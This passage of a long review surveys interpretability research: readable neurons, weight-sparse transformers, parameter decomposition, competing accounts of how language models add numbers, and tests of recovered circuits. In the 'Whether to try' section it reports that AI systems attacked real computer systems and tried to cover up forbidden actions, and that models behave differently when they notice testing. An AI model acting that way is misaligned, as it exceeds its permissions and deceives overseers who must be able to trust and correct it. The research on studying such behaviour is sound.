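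The method needs no extra training, and since neurons are part of the model, there is no copying error to correct. However, an analyst has to interpret neurons that may respond to several unrelated things. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, suggest that this is easier when the analyst looks at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the Gospel of John. The link between them is the word "John", which the neuron promotes. In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

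Neurons can also help detect harmful text. In a second post, Shone and Dunlap report that selected neurons did this better than keyword searches, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labeled examples.

### Are most neurons readable?

In October 2026, a much stronger claim about neurons set off a public argument. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, had helped write the 2020 paper about the neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he now argues that he and others misread that evidence. The image model in the 2020 paper, InceptionV1, had design flaws that made its last layers hard to read. After he retrained it with ordinary design improvements but the same size and data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article,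 reports his new explanation that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape found in both.

Cammarata thinks that most neurons with several apparent meanings began with a single meaning. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would think the two meanings were an arbitrary mixture. Neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open model, can be active in a positive or a negative direction, and Cammarata counts each direction as a pole. From rough audits, he estimates that about 90 percent of these poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He warns that the new figures depend on what counts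 as one job and on how much weight one gives to weak activity.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, gives more precise measurements for another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many alternative MLPs. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of active expert neurons at each step, the model's loss rose by 2.9 percent. AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Given only a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. When the researchers removed a neuron and put back the activity its description predicted, they repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage. This worked best for strong activity, which also has the largest effect on the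 model.

Critics have disputed both the evidence and the conclusions drawn from it. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) objects that the results depend on the texts the researchers used. Analysts most need explanations when a model does something unexpected, so the post recommends testing on gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. Distinguishing the passages that activate a neuron most strongly from random text is also a fairly easy test.

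inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the switching-off experiment on 23 open models and counted how many neurons each needed to keep its loss within the same 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of ordinary models. Even the 2.9 percent may be a bigger loss than it seems, since Bushnaq's complaint about SAEs was precisely that a small rise in loss can correspond to a lot of lost training.

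These figures are compatible with Arora's circuit of 100 neurons, because that circuit only has to explain why a model prefers "are" to "is", while the 286,000 neurons support everything the model predicts about the next token. They are also compatible with Cammarata's 90 percent. If he is right, an analyst can name most of these neurons, which would be a considerable advance, but the names alone would not give the algorithm. Jacob Hilton of ARC estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models, and Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*. Hilton's figure is hard to check because there is no agreed way to measure how much of a model people understand. The tests by Tigges and colleagues show that Potts's verdict is too harsh on the claim about individual neurons, but it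 is a fairer judgment of the hope that whole computations will also be readable.

### Models with mostly zero weights

Another approach is to train a model that is easier to read from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of a model's weights to be zero during training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron in such a model has few inputs and outputs, which makes it harder for the model to spread one concept over many neurons and mix it with others.

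The researchers trained these models on Python code and gave them simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while it still performed well, replacing the activity of the removed parts with its average. The circuit that remained for quotation marks was simple enough for them to follow weight by weight. Neurons in an early layer detect that a token is a quotation mark and whether it is single or double. A later attention head finds the earlier quotation mark and copies its type to the end of the text, and the model then predicts the matching mark. On average, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss.

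Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as an ordinary model of similar ability, so no company would train a frontier model this way. They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond some tens of millions of nonzero weights. Moreover, the method explains the new sparse model, not an existing one. We would still not know how Haiku adds even if we perfectly understood a sparse model that added the same numbers. The researchers have preliminary results on training a sparse model alongside an existing one, with learned connections that translate activations between them, but the translation needs the same kind of checking as a replacement model.

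### Splitting up the weights

SAEs and transcoders break activations into parts. Parameter decomposition breaks up the weights instead, on the idea that a network's mechanisms are in its weights and that activations are only what passes through them. Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey (2025) developed a practical form in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. It writes each table of weights W as a sum of very simple tables,

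W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ.

Each term detects one direction, v, in its input and writes one direction, u, to its output. Any table has many such decompositions, so the method needs a rule for choosing one. A second network learns to estimate how important each term is for each input. Training shrinks the unimportant terms by random amounts and checks that the output stays the same, while a penalty keeps the number of important terms low. If a term plays no part in finding the capital of Texas, removing some or all of it should not affect the answer "Austin".

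The parts add up to the original weights, so the method needs no error node, and it applies to attention weights as well as to MLPs. Attribution graphs are weakest in these two areas. So far, though, the evidence comes from much smaller models. An earlier version of the method required too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings for anything but toy networks. The 2025 version recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks more accurately and handled slightly larger networks. Casper Christensen and Logan Riggs then applied it to a toy transformer in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) and found the expected two-step circuit for continuing a repeated sequence. In GPT-2 small, they located parts of the weights that correspond to concepts such as "golf" and "basketball", but did not recover a complete algorithm for anything the model does.

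### What a full account would need

None of these methods comes close to explaining everything a frontier model does. A full account would first need better coverage. With about a hundred active features per token, a 10,000-token conversation has around a million of them, not counting the edges. Much of the remaining behavior is in the error nodes, and analysts can easily miss rare behavior even when they have the right parts. For example, Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado with a second, rare role involving tornadoes, which someone who read only its most typical passages would probably never find.

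A full trace would also have to explain attention, and features can in principle help here too. How strongly an attention head reads from a position depends on the product of two lists of numbers, one from the reading position and one from the position being read. Each list is roughly a sum over features, so the product is a sum over pairs of features. A head might read from "Dallas" because a "looking for a place" feature at the reading position matches a "city" feature at "Dallas". Harish Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added such pairs to attribution graphs in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. This makes the graphs more complete but also larger, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) describes a project to replace every attention and MLP component of GPT-2 with one of three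 kinds of transcoder.

An attribution graph also applies to only one prompt, whereas an algorithm should cover others. Ameisen and colleagues tried to read the connections between features directly, without any prompt. Many of these connections have large weights but no effect in practice, because they join features that are rarely active together. The connections still helped the researchers work out how the model adds small numbers, where they could compare a feature's responses across every pair of inputs. For Dallas, the swaps with California and China similarly show that one step works for several places, but they don't show which places it fails for.

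Anthropic estimated that a short prompt takes a person a few hours to analyze. At that rate, one person would need more than a decade of full-time work to read a graph for every token of a 10,000-token conversation. The agents that Tigges and colleagues used to describe neurons are a first step toward automating this work. Some methods go further and train a language model to turn activations directly into text, but that text is also an explanation that could be wrong.

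### Whether to try

The size of this task has led some leading groups to abandon it as their main goal. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering over the previous year. The team planned to work directly on problems that matter for developing highly capable AI safely, choosing those where its skills gave it an advantage and measuring progress by experiment. Neel Nanda, who had led the work on modular addition, was among those who changed direction.

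The team's own experience was part of the reason. Its researchers had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, and reported in 2025 that detectors built from SAE features were worse than simple probes at catching new kinds of harmful request. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes research on how models behave when they realize that someone is testing them. He says that the search for near-complete understanding contributed nothing useful to this research, and that the team made progress by taking the difference between the activations on a single pair of prompts.

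Leo Gao, who worked on the weight-sparse models, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares understanding mechanisms to using a debugger, which lets a programmer look inside a running program. Without one, a programmer can print a few values at a time and guess, but may not notice for a long time that a basic assumption is false. Looking inside matters most when two explanations predict the same behavior, as when a model might be well behaved or might only be pretending. Gao also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from present ones, so he thinks general knowledge of how networks compute will stay useful longer than tricks that work on current models. He also argues that progress in ambitious research can be measured, because researchers can check whether their circuits are getting smaller and more faithful.

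The pragmatists have the better record on large models so far, since subtracting a direction from activations works on models far too large for Gao's circuits. Their methods are less useful for telling apart two procedures that give the same result. A probe might show that a model represented Texas, but an analyst needs to know how the steps connect to tell whether Texas led to Austin or was a by-product. Circuits are better for tracing those connections, though that doesn't mean anyone needs a circuit for everything a model does.

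A year later, Anthropic's team, which had developed attribution graphs, described a similar change. Its main goal used to be to fully understand a network's mechanisms. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on research into how models think at other levels of detail. One reason is that people can learn less than before from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Another reason is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why.

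Lindsey writes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted or what drove its decision. An investigator can work this out for one incident without explaining the entire model, just as Lindsey and colleagues could test for Texas without explaining the rest of Haiku's knowledge. But the investigator still needs some assurance that the model used the features and connections in the diagram.

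## Rival accounts of how language models add numbers

Agreement between groups that worked separately would provide some of that assurance. Addition is a good task for checking for such agreement because several groups have studied how pretrained language models add. Their accounts differ partly because models split numbers into tokens differently. Llama 3 has a single token for each number up to 999, so it predicts 402 in one step. Mistral-7B and Gemma 2 write 4, 0 and 2 one after the other, so they have to choose the 4 before writing the digits it may depend on.

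### Answers produced in one step

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied basic arithmetic in four open models. They used activation patching to find the attention heads and MLP layers that mattered, then replaced the activity of everything else with its average. In Llama 3 8B, the parts left intact kept 96 percent of the full model's performance, measured by the score they gave the right answer. From the middle layers on, about 200 neurons per layer were enough.

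Most of these neurons followed simple rules. For example, one was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and others responded to whether a number was even. The researchers sorted 91 percent of the most important neurons into such types and concluded that the model uses a "bag of heuristics", in which each rule slightly raises the scores of some answers and the right answer's score rises the most. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems covered by that rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent. But the rules did not explain the model's mistakes well. Problems it got wrong had more applicable neurons on average than problems it got right, and those neurons raised the right answer's score only slightly less.

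Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, described two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, very differently. They found that the models place a number on several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and also along a line. On the circle with period 10, for instance, 7, 17 and 27 share a position. A circle combined with a line makes a helix, so they wrote the activations for a number a as

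helix(a) = C · (a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10, 100),

where C is a table of fitted weights. Patching this nine-term formula into GPT-J in place of the real activations restored most of the right answer's score (7.2 of 8.3 points). A polynomial with as many terms restored 3.1.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J's attention heads copy the helices that represent a and b to the last position, MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a+b, and later layers turn it into an answer. They call this the clock algorithm, after the one Nanda and colleagues found in small networks. When they replaced the inputs to the model's most important neurons with waves fitted to those inputs, the model kept about 75 percent of the performance it had with the real inputs. They could not isolate the step that combines the two helices.

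In a third account, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers through parallel pathways, one for approximate size and one for the final digit. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for approximate size, the final-digit pathway did not change. When they reversed the addition-table feature for 6 and 9 instead, the model's answers spread over about five numbers.

The fourth account comes from Goodfire. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month is six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, rather than moving six steps around the circle of 12 on which it represents months. Using distributed alignment search, the researchers traced the addition to the MLP in layer 18. When they copied the activations for the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended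 to answer February. When they copied activations from questions about months into addition prompts, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60 percent of the time, and it never named a month.

In that layer's MLP, 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of the total, perform most of this computation. Removing them cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 percent, while removing all the layer's other neurons cut it only to 86 percent. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* explains that groups of these neurons compute the sum separately on each circle. For 6+8, one group computes a remainder of 0 after division by 2, another a remainder of 4 after division by 5, and so on. However, the researchers could control the answer by moving the activations around these circles only after enlarging the circles to many times their natural size, so Goodfire calls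 the account incomplete.

Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, used linear probes to map Llama 3 8B Instruct layer by layer. The form of the problem, such as whether it adds a number to itself, became readable first. Sums and carries became readable by about layer 19, and the digits of the result were most readable after layer 28. The correct next token became the model's top choice only in the last ten layers. Yan stresses that the probes show what information can be read, but the model may not use it. The evidence about carries is especially weak because a linear probe can itself add the two final digits and compare the total with 10. Its success may only show when both numbers reach the last position.

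### Answers written digit by digit

The first digit of 147+255 depends on whether the tens column produces a carry. The tens digits add up to 9, so that depends on the units. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, in *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), propose that models look only one column ahead. Under this rule, models carry if that column adds up to 10 or more, don't carry if it adds up to 8 or less, and guess if it adds up to 9. Adding more numbers makes more column totals ambiguous, and the models' accuracy on the first digit fell roughly as the rule predicts.

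The group also tested the rule with an interchange intervention on Gemma 2 9B. The base sum was 347+231, whose answer begins with 5, and the source sums had tens digits that produce a carry, such as 347+482. When the researchers swapped in the activity of neurons associated with the tens digit from the source sums, the probability of 5 fell by 49.6 percentage points and that of 6 rose by 48.8.

*How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few attention heads in the middle layers transmit the carry by reading from the next column to the right as the model writes a digit. When the researchers stopped two of these heads from reading that column in Gemma 7B, accuracy on sums with a simple carry dropped from 99.3 to 1.5 percent. The model still added the digits but left out the carry, so the digit it wrote was one too low.

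Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, argue that the carry is a matter of degree. They studied Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, adding three ten-digit numbers. In their account, the model estimates a "carry potential", which for a three-digit sum is

Φ = (sum of the tens digits)/10 + (sum of the units digits)/100.

The carry into the hundreds is the whole-number part of Φ. The model's estimate of Φ is noisy, so the model makes most of its mistakes when Φ is close to a whole number. A noise level of about 0.05 fitted the error rates fairly well (R² = 0.80). When the researchers rebuilt the model's digits from its internal column sums and the true carries, 96.0 percent were right. With the true column sums and the model's internal carry estimates, 90.5 percent were right, so the model's carries seem to be less accurate than its column sums.

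### The accounts side by side

| Study | Models | Numbers added | Method | Account | Share explained, or nearest measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | Two, up to 1,000 in Llama 3 8B | Patching, removing neurons | Many narrow rules | 96% of the right answer's score |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Two, 0 to 99 | Fitted waves, patching | Helix and clock | About 75% of the performance of key neurons |
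| Ameisen and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Two, up to two digits | Attribution graph, interventions | Parallel paths for size and final digit | Interventions on 36+59 mostly as expected |
| Feucht and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Two, 1 to 100, plus months, weekdays and hours | Alignment search, removing neurons | One shared addition module | 86% accuracy with 28 neurons in layer 18, 95% with all |
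| Yan | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Two, one to six digits | Linear probes | Four stages | No causal measure; probes mostly reach 95% or more |
| Baeumel and colleagues | Mistral-7B, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3 8B and 70B | Two to eleven, mostly three-digit | Accuracy by digit, probes, patching | Looking one column ahead | Swap moves about 49 points of probability |
| Wang and colleagues | Mistral-7B, Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B | Two, of varying length | Patching and blocking attention heads | Heads that transmit the carry | Blocking two heads: 99.3% to 1.5% in Gemma |
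| Wen and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Three, ten-digit | Probes, steering | Noisy, continuous carry | 80% of the variance in error rates |

The figures in the last column can't be ranked. The 96 percent covers only problems the model already got right, the 86 percent was measured with all but one layer intact, and the 80 percent describes errors rather than answers.

### Which accounts contradict each other

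Much of the difference between the narrow rules and the helix is in how they describe the same kind of neuron, although they look like the clearest contradiction because both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. If a neuron is active whenever a sum ends in 4, Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a rule about remainders, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would fit a wave with period 10 to it, and both descriptions would be right.

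The accounts disagree mainly about whether the neurons share an intermediate result. If the middle layers build a single representation of a+b, changing it should affect every neuron that uses it. If the model only adds up the contributions of separate rules, no such representation exists. Patching experiments with the a+b helix support a shared result. They are weaker evidence for the clock method, which adds angles, because a method like the pizza, which averages positions, could produce the same helix.

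Haiku's pathways fit both accounts at a coarser level. Ameisen and colleagues say that their findings broadly agree with the bag of heuristics, and the two pathways also resemble the helix's short and long periods. The details differ because an addition-table entry for "6 and 9" isn't a wave like those in the helix account. This difference may come from the tools as much as from the models, since transcoder training favors features that are rarely active and fitting waves can't produce any other kind of description.

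The Goodfire account mostly adds detail to the helix. Both groups studied Llama 3.1 8B and found the same four periods, and Feucht and colleagues also found periods of 20 and 50. They may also have found part of the missing step. Each neuron in Llama's MLPs multiplies two readings of its input. In questions about months, weekdays and hours, roughly 17 of the 28 neurons take one number from each reading, which gives the kind of multiplication the clock needs. In ordinary sums, however, every neuron mixed both numbers in both readings, and GPT-J's simpler neurons have no such multiplication.

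The 28 neurons don't contradict the thousands in the bag of heuristics, because they are all in one layer and the researchers left the other layers working. The module also handles months, much as Haiku's feature for 6 and 9 helped predict the year of a journal volume.

Yan's stages describe when information appears, so they are compatible with most accounts of how the model computes it. The probes' accuracy on sums rises sharply at layers 16 to 19, which matches the location of the module in layer 18. One discrepancy is that Nikankin and colleagues could read the whole answer with high accuracy from about layer 16, while the accuracy of Yan's probes for single digits peaked after layer 28. The two studies used closely related models but different prompts and probes.

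An earlier paper seems to contradict the helix and Goodfire accounts of which layers do which part of the addition. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) concluded that MLP layers mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention layers mainly handle remainders. In the later studies, MLPs do both. But Zhou and colleagues examined a version of GPT-2 with extra training on addition, so both conclusions could be right.

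Among the accounts of digit-by-digit writing, the one-column rule and the carry heads fit together well, because the rule describes what information the model uses and the carry-heads account shows attention heads moving it. Both are inconsistent with the continuous-carry account on what happens to information from digits further right.

Comparisons between the two families of accounts mostly involve different tasks. A model that predicts 402 as one token does not have to write the 4 before the other digits. Baeumel and colleagues therefore gave Llama 3 six-digit numbers, which it writes in two blocks of three digits. They found errors when a carry into the first block started two columns away. The model could use remainders within a block and look one column ahead between blocks. The continuous carry is conceptually closer to Haiku's estimate of size, because both let a model work out the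 carry from an approximate quantity.

### One sum, two predictions

An interchange intervention on 147+255 would distinguish the one-column rule from the continuous carry. The analyst would replace the information about the units with that from another sum, leaving the hundreds and tens unchanged. With the original units, 7 and 5, the carry potential is 9/10 + 12/100 = 1.02, just above 1, so the correct first digit is 4. With the units of 140+250 it falls to 0.90, and with those of 149+259 it rises to 1.08.

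Under the one-column rule, the tens still add up to 9, so the model still guesses between 3 and 4. In the continuous account, the chance of a 4 is the chance that Φ plus noise is at least 1. The last column of the table uses the noise level from Qwen3-4B.

| Units digits | Φ | Chance of 4, one-column rule | Chance of 4, continuous carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 5 (no swap) | 1.02 | 50% | 66% |
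| 0 and 0 | 0.90 | 50% | 2% |
| 9 and 9 | 1.08 | 50% | 95% |

The exact percentages would differ in another model, but any moderate level of noise would make the units matter. The same test would reveal almost nothing with 147+293, because the tens add up to 13, so both accounts predict a hundreds digit of 4 whatever the units are.

Existing results are mixed. Baeumel and colleagues tested 200 sums whose tens digits add up to 9, 100 with a carry from the units and 100 without. A model with no information about the units should average about 50 percent on the first digit across the two sets, however it guesses. Mistral got the complete answer right in 77 and 71 percent of cases, and Gemma 2 9B in 94 and 80 percent. These models must have had some information from two columns away, so the strict one-column rule underestimates them.

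The researchers calculated from their rule that accuracy on the first digit could not exceed 97.4 percent for two numbers. This limit is also too high, because they treated all 19 possible column totals as equally likely, when 10 of the 100 pairs of digits add up to 9. For random digits, the limit is about 95 percent, and Gemma 2 9B scored 98.8 percent.

Wang and colleagues, however, ran an experiment on Mistral that was close to the proposed swap. They patched activations from sums with a carry into similar sums without one. When the carry came from the next column, patching a single attention head changed the probability of the carried digit by up to 50 percentage points. When it came from two columns away, the largest effect was about two percentage points. The model seems to use a one-column rule, though information about the more distant carry could be spread over many heads that each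 contribute a little.

The two accounts may also be versions of one mechanism. In the formula for Φ, each column counts for a tenth as much as the one to its left. With enough noise, the model would lose the contribution of every column beyond the next one and behave as the one-column rule predicts. This would also explain why the pattern of errors that Wen and colleagues found doesn't show which account is right. The one-column rule also predicts errors near whole-number values of Φ, because sums with those values have ambiguous columns.

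### Common ground and the schoolbook method

The studies agree on several points. In most of them, attention heads bring information about the numbers to the position where the model predicts the answer, and MLPs in the middle layers do much of the combining. Models that produce the answer in one step compute several partial descriptions of the sum at once, such as its remainder and its approximate size. No group found a model that starts with the units and passes carries leftward through all the columns.

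None of these studies tests two of the accounts against each other on the same model with the same prompts. Llama 3 8B or one of its close relatives would be the obvious choice for such a test, since five of the eight studies in the table used one of them. Until someone runs one, we can't tell how much of the remaining disagreement comes from differences between the models and how much from differences between the methods.

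The carry heads come closest to the schoolbook method, though none of the accounts matches all of it. Blocking these heads removes the carry and leaves the rest of the column sum intact. Yan's probes can detect carries, but those carries may or may not play any part in the addition. The helix and Goodfire accounts have nothing to carry, because going past 10 on a circle leads back to the start.

For two-digit numbers, looking one column ahead is enough to do the carrying in the school method. In 44+28, the carry into the tens can come only from 4+8. If Gemma 7B said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens, that would be much more accurate than the same explanation from Haiku, even though Gemma writes the tens digit first.

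## How to test a recovered account

Yan's probes and the blocked attention heads in Gemma both bear on whether language models carry, but they don't support equally strong claims. Eftekharizadeh distinguishes four claims that researchers often run together:

1. The information is present, so someone can read it from the activations.
2. A part of the network gets credit for an effect on the output.
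3. Changing that part changes the output.
4. The model uses the information, so the output depends on what the part represents and not only on whether someone disturbs it.

Each claim can be true when the next one is false.

### The four claims in tiny networks

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number x, computes three units from it, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. The output always equals x.

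| Unit | Value | Weight | Does it hold x? | Does changing it change the output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 0 | Yes | No |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | No | Yes |
| 3 | x | 1 | Yes | Yes |

Unit 1 encodes x but has no effect on the output because its weight is zero. A probe could read x from it perfectly, but an attribution method would give it a score of zero.

An attribution method can credit a part even when removing that part would not change the output. For example, a network might copy its input X into A and B and output 1 if either is 1. When X is 1, both copies are active and connected to the output, so a method that multiplies activity by connection strength credits each of them. But switching off A alone leaves the output at 1.

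Language models have similar backups. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 small for the task in which Kristi gives someone a mango and the model has to name the recipient. Some features were strongly active for one particular name. Switching off one of these features reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one by about 0.7, compared with an average lead of 3.7. With fifteen of them switched off at once, the model was still right on 98 percent of prompts. The features that responded most selectively to one name tended to have less effect on the answer.

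Changing a part can change the output even if the network doesn't use any information in that part. Unit 2 is always 0, so it holds nothing about x, but setting it to 2 raises the output by 4. Similarly, disabling a part that a language model needs for every sentence will probably spoil the model's arithmetic, but this doesn't mean that the part holds a digit. To support the fourth claim, a researcher has to change what a part represents and show that the output changes to match, as interchange interventions try to do.

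### Removing everything outside a circuit

Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating, or knocking out, everything outside it and checking whether the network can still do the task. If the task has one right and one wrong answer, they compare the right answer's lead before and after:

score = 100 × (lead with only the circuit intact) / (lead in the full model).

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tried several versions of this test on the best-known circuit in a language model. Kevin Wang and others had found the circuit by hand in GPT-2 small. It performs the same task of naming the person who receives something, and it had scored 87 percent.

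To ablate a part, a researcher replaces its value with another, such as zero, its average over many prompts, or its value on a different prompt. The researcher can replace the part's entire output or only what it sends along particular connections, at every position in the text or only at some. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead of whole outputs, the scores rose substantially. In the version that best matched the original claim about the circuit, the median score was well above 100 percent. Scores fell when they used values from another prompt instead of averages, and when they ablated every position.

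The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the full model's leads on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average lead by the model's gives a score of 89 percent, but scoring each prompt separately and then averaging gives 138 percent. The real circuit's scores also varied widely between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. A good average may therefore hide many prompts on which the circuit behaves very differently from the model.

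A score above 100 percent means the parts outside the circuit were pushing the model away from the right answer. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 348 percent for a circuit in a small Pythia model and 7 percent for one in Gemma. So the score isn't the share of a model's behavior that a circuit explains.

Some of the variation arises because different ablations test for different things. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer that researchers had compiled from a program instead of training it, so its algorithm was known. The model outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which doesn't depend on the text. Setting that connection to zero destroys the position information, so the circuit has to include the connection. Replacing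 its value with the one from another text changes nothing, so the circuit can leave the connection out. Both circuits are correct, but only the first includes keeping track of position as part of the task. Three automatic methods for finding circuits seemed to make mistakes when judged against the first circuit, but all three recovered the second perfectly.

In other cases, one kind of ablation reveals an error that another does not. With two copies of the input, the account that mentions only A passes if the researcher sets B to zero. It fails if B instead takes its value from a random input, because B will sometimes be 1 when X is 0, which makes the output wrong. This happens a quarter of the time if X is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

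### Causal scrubbing

Lawrence Chan and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research developed a stricter test called causal scrubbing. An account implies that some differences between inputs don't matter to a given part of the network. The researcher replaces that part's activation with one from another input that the account treats as equivalent, does the same throughout, and checks whether performance stays the same.

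Causal scrubbing tests an account by making many changes to a network's activations that should not affect its answer if the account is right. Suppose a network adds a, b and c, and an account holds that one part stores a+b, another stores c, and nothing else matters. For the input (1, 2, 3), the researcher can take the first part's activation from (2, 1, 8), where a+b is also 3, the second part's from (6, 4, 3), where c is also 3, and all other activations from random inputs. If the account is right, the network should still answer 6. If the first part really stored b+c, its value would change from 5 to 9 and the answer would probably change too. In an interchange intervention, the researcher instead changes the value of a variable and checks whether the network gives the new answer the account predicts.

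A vague account can pass easily. If it allows every part of the model to depend on the whole input, no two different inputs are equivalent, so the researcher can't replace anything and performance can't fall. A pass is therefore strong evidence for the account only if it permits many replacements.

The full test also takes a lot of compute because it treats every path from input to output separately. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through one of 12 attention heads or skip them, and then go through the MLP or skip it. That gives 26 options per layer and about 10¹⁷ paths through the 12 layers. Miller and colleagues say the approach is often intractable in practice, and they left it out of their experiments.

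### Swaps that wake a dormant pathway

An intervention can also produce exactly the predicted answer by a route that the network never normally takes. In the network with three units, an analyst might look for x along a direction that combines units 1 and 2 equally. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Swapping along this direction gives the two units the sum they had on the source, 5, but keeps the difference they had on the base, 1. They therefore become 3 and 2, while unit 3 stays at 1. The output is

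0×3 + 2×2 + 1×1 = 5.

The network now behaves as if its input had been 5, although unit 3, which normally determines the output, still holds 1. The swap used the information in unit 1 to switch on unit 2. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because the analyst would think the network stored x along a direction that it doesn't use.

They found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that records whether the giver in a sentence is named first or second. They searched the MLP in layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. Swapping the MLP's entire activation increased the right name's lead by 8 percent, but swapping along one direction within it reduced the lead by 47 percent.

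Like unit 1, at least three quarters of the dimensions of that MLP's activations have no effect on its output. When the researchers removed the part of the direction in those dimensions, the reduction shrank from 47 to 13.5 percent. A direction they found in the residual stream was much more convincing. It reduced the lead by 141 percent, enough to make the model prefer the wrong name on average, and by 127.5 percent after the same correction.

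*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) disputes this interpretation. Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed distributed alignment search, consider the search a failure because the direction in the MLP changed the model's answer in only 4 percent of cases, and their own work routinely produces much higher interchange intervention accuracy. They also object to measuring the lead, because it can halve without changing the answer. This happens if the right name's probability falls from 50.5 to 50.25 percent and the wrong name has the rest. Makelov and colleagues had argued that such shifts matter because several parts of a model often contribute to one signal, and three parts that each reduce the lead by half of its original size would together reliably change the answer.

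Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the ineffective part of a direction can make a good direction look bad. Unit 3 does carry x, but they calculate that after this correction, swapping it from 1 to 5 gives an output of only 1.8. However, Makelov and colleagues rescale the corrected direction to its standard length before using it, which restores the output to 5. The misleading combination of units 1 and 2 also gives 5 after rescaling, so the check can't distinguish the two directions in this small network. It is more likely to distinguish them in GPT-2, where the MLP outputs 768 numbers instead of one.

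Part of the dispute is about the word "illusion". Wu and colleagues think such directions reflect how networks really represent information, and a swap that works does give an analyst control. But someone checking a model's explanation needs to know how the model reached its answer when nobody intervened. A large effect from swapping one direction is a warning sign for this purpose if swapping the whole part has almost no effect. Requiring high accuracy on new examples would also have ruled out this direction, so the two groups' advice is largely compatible.

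### Controls on untrained networks

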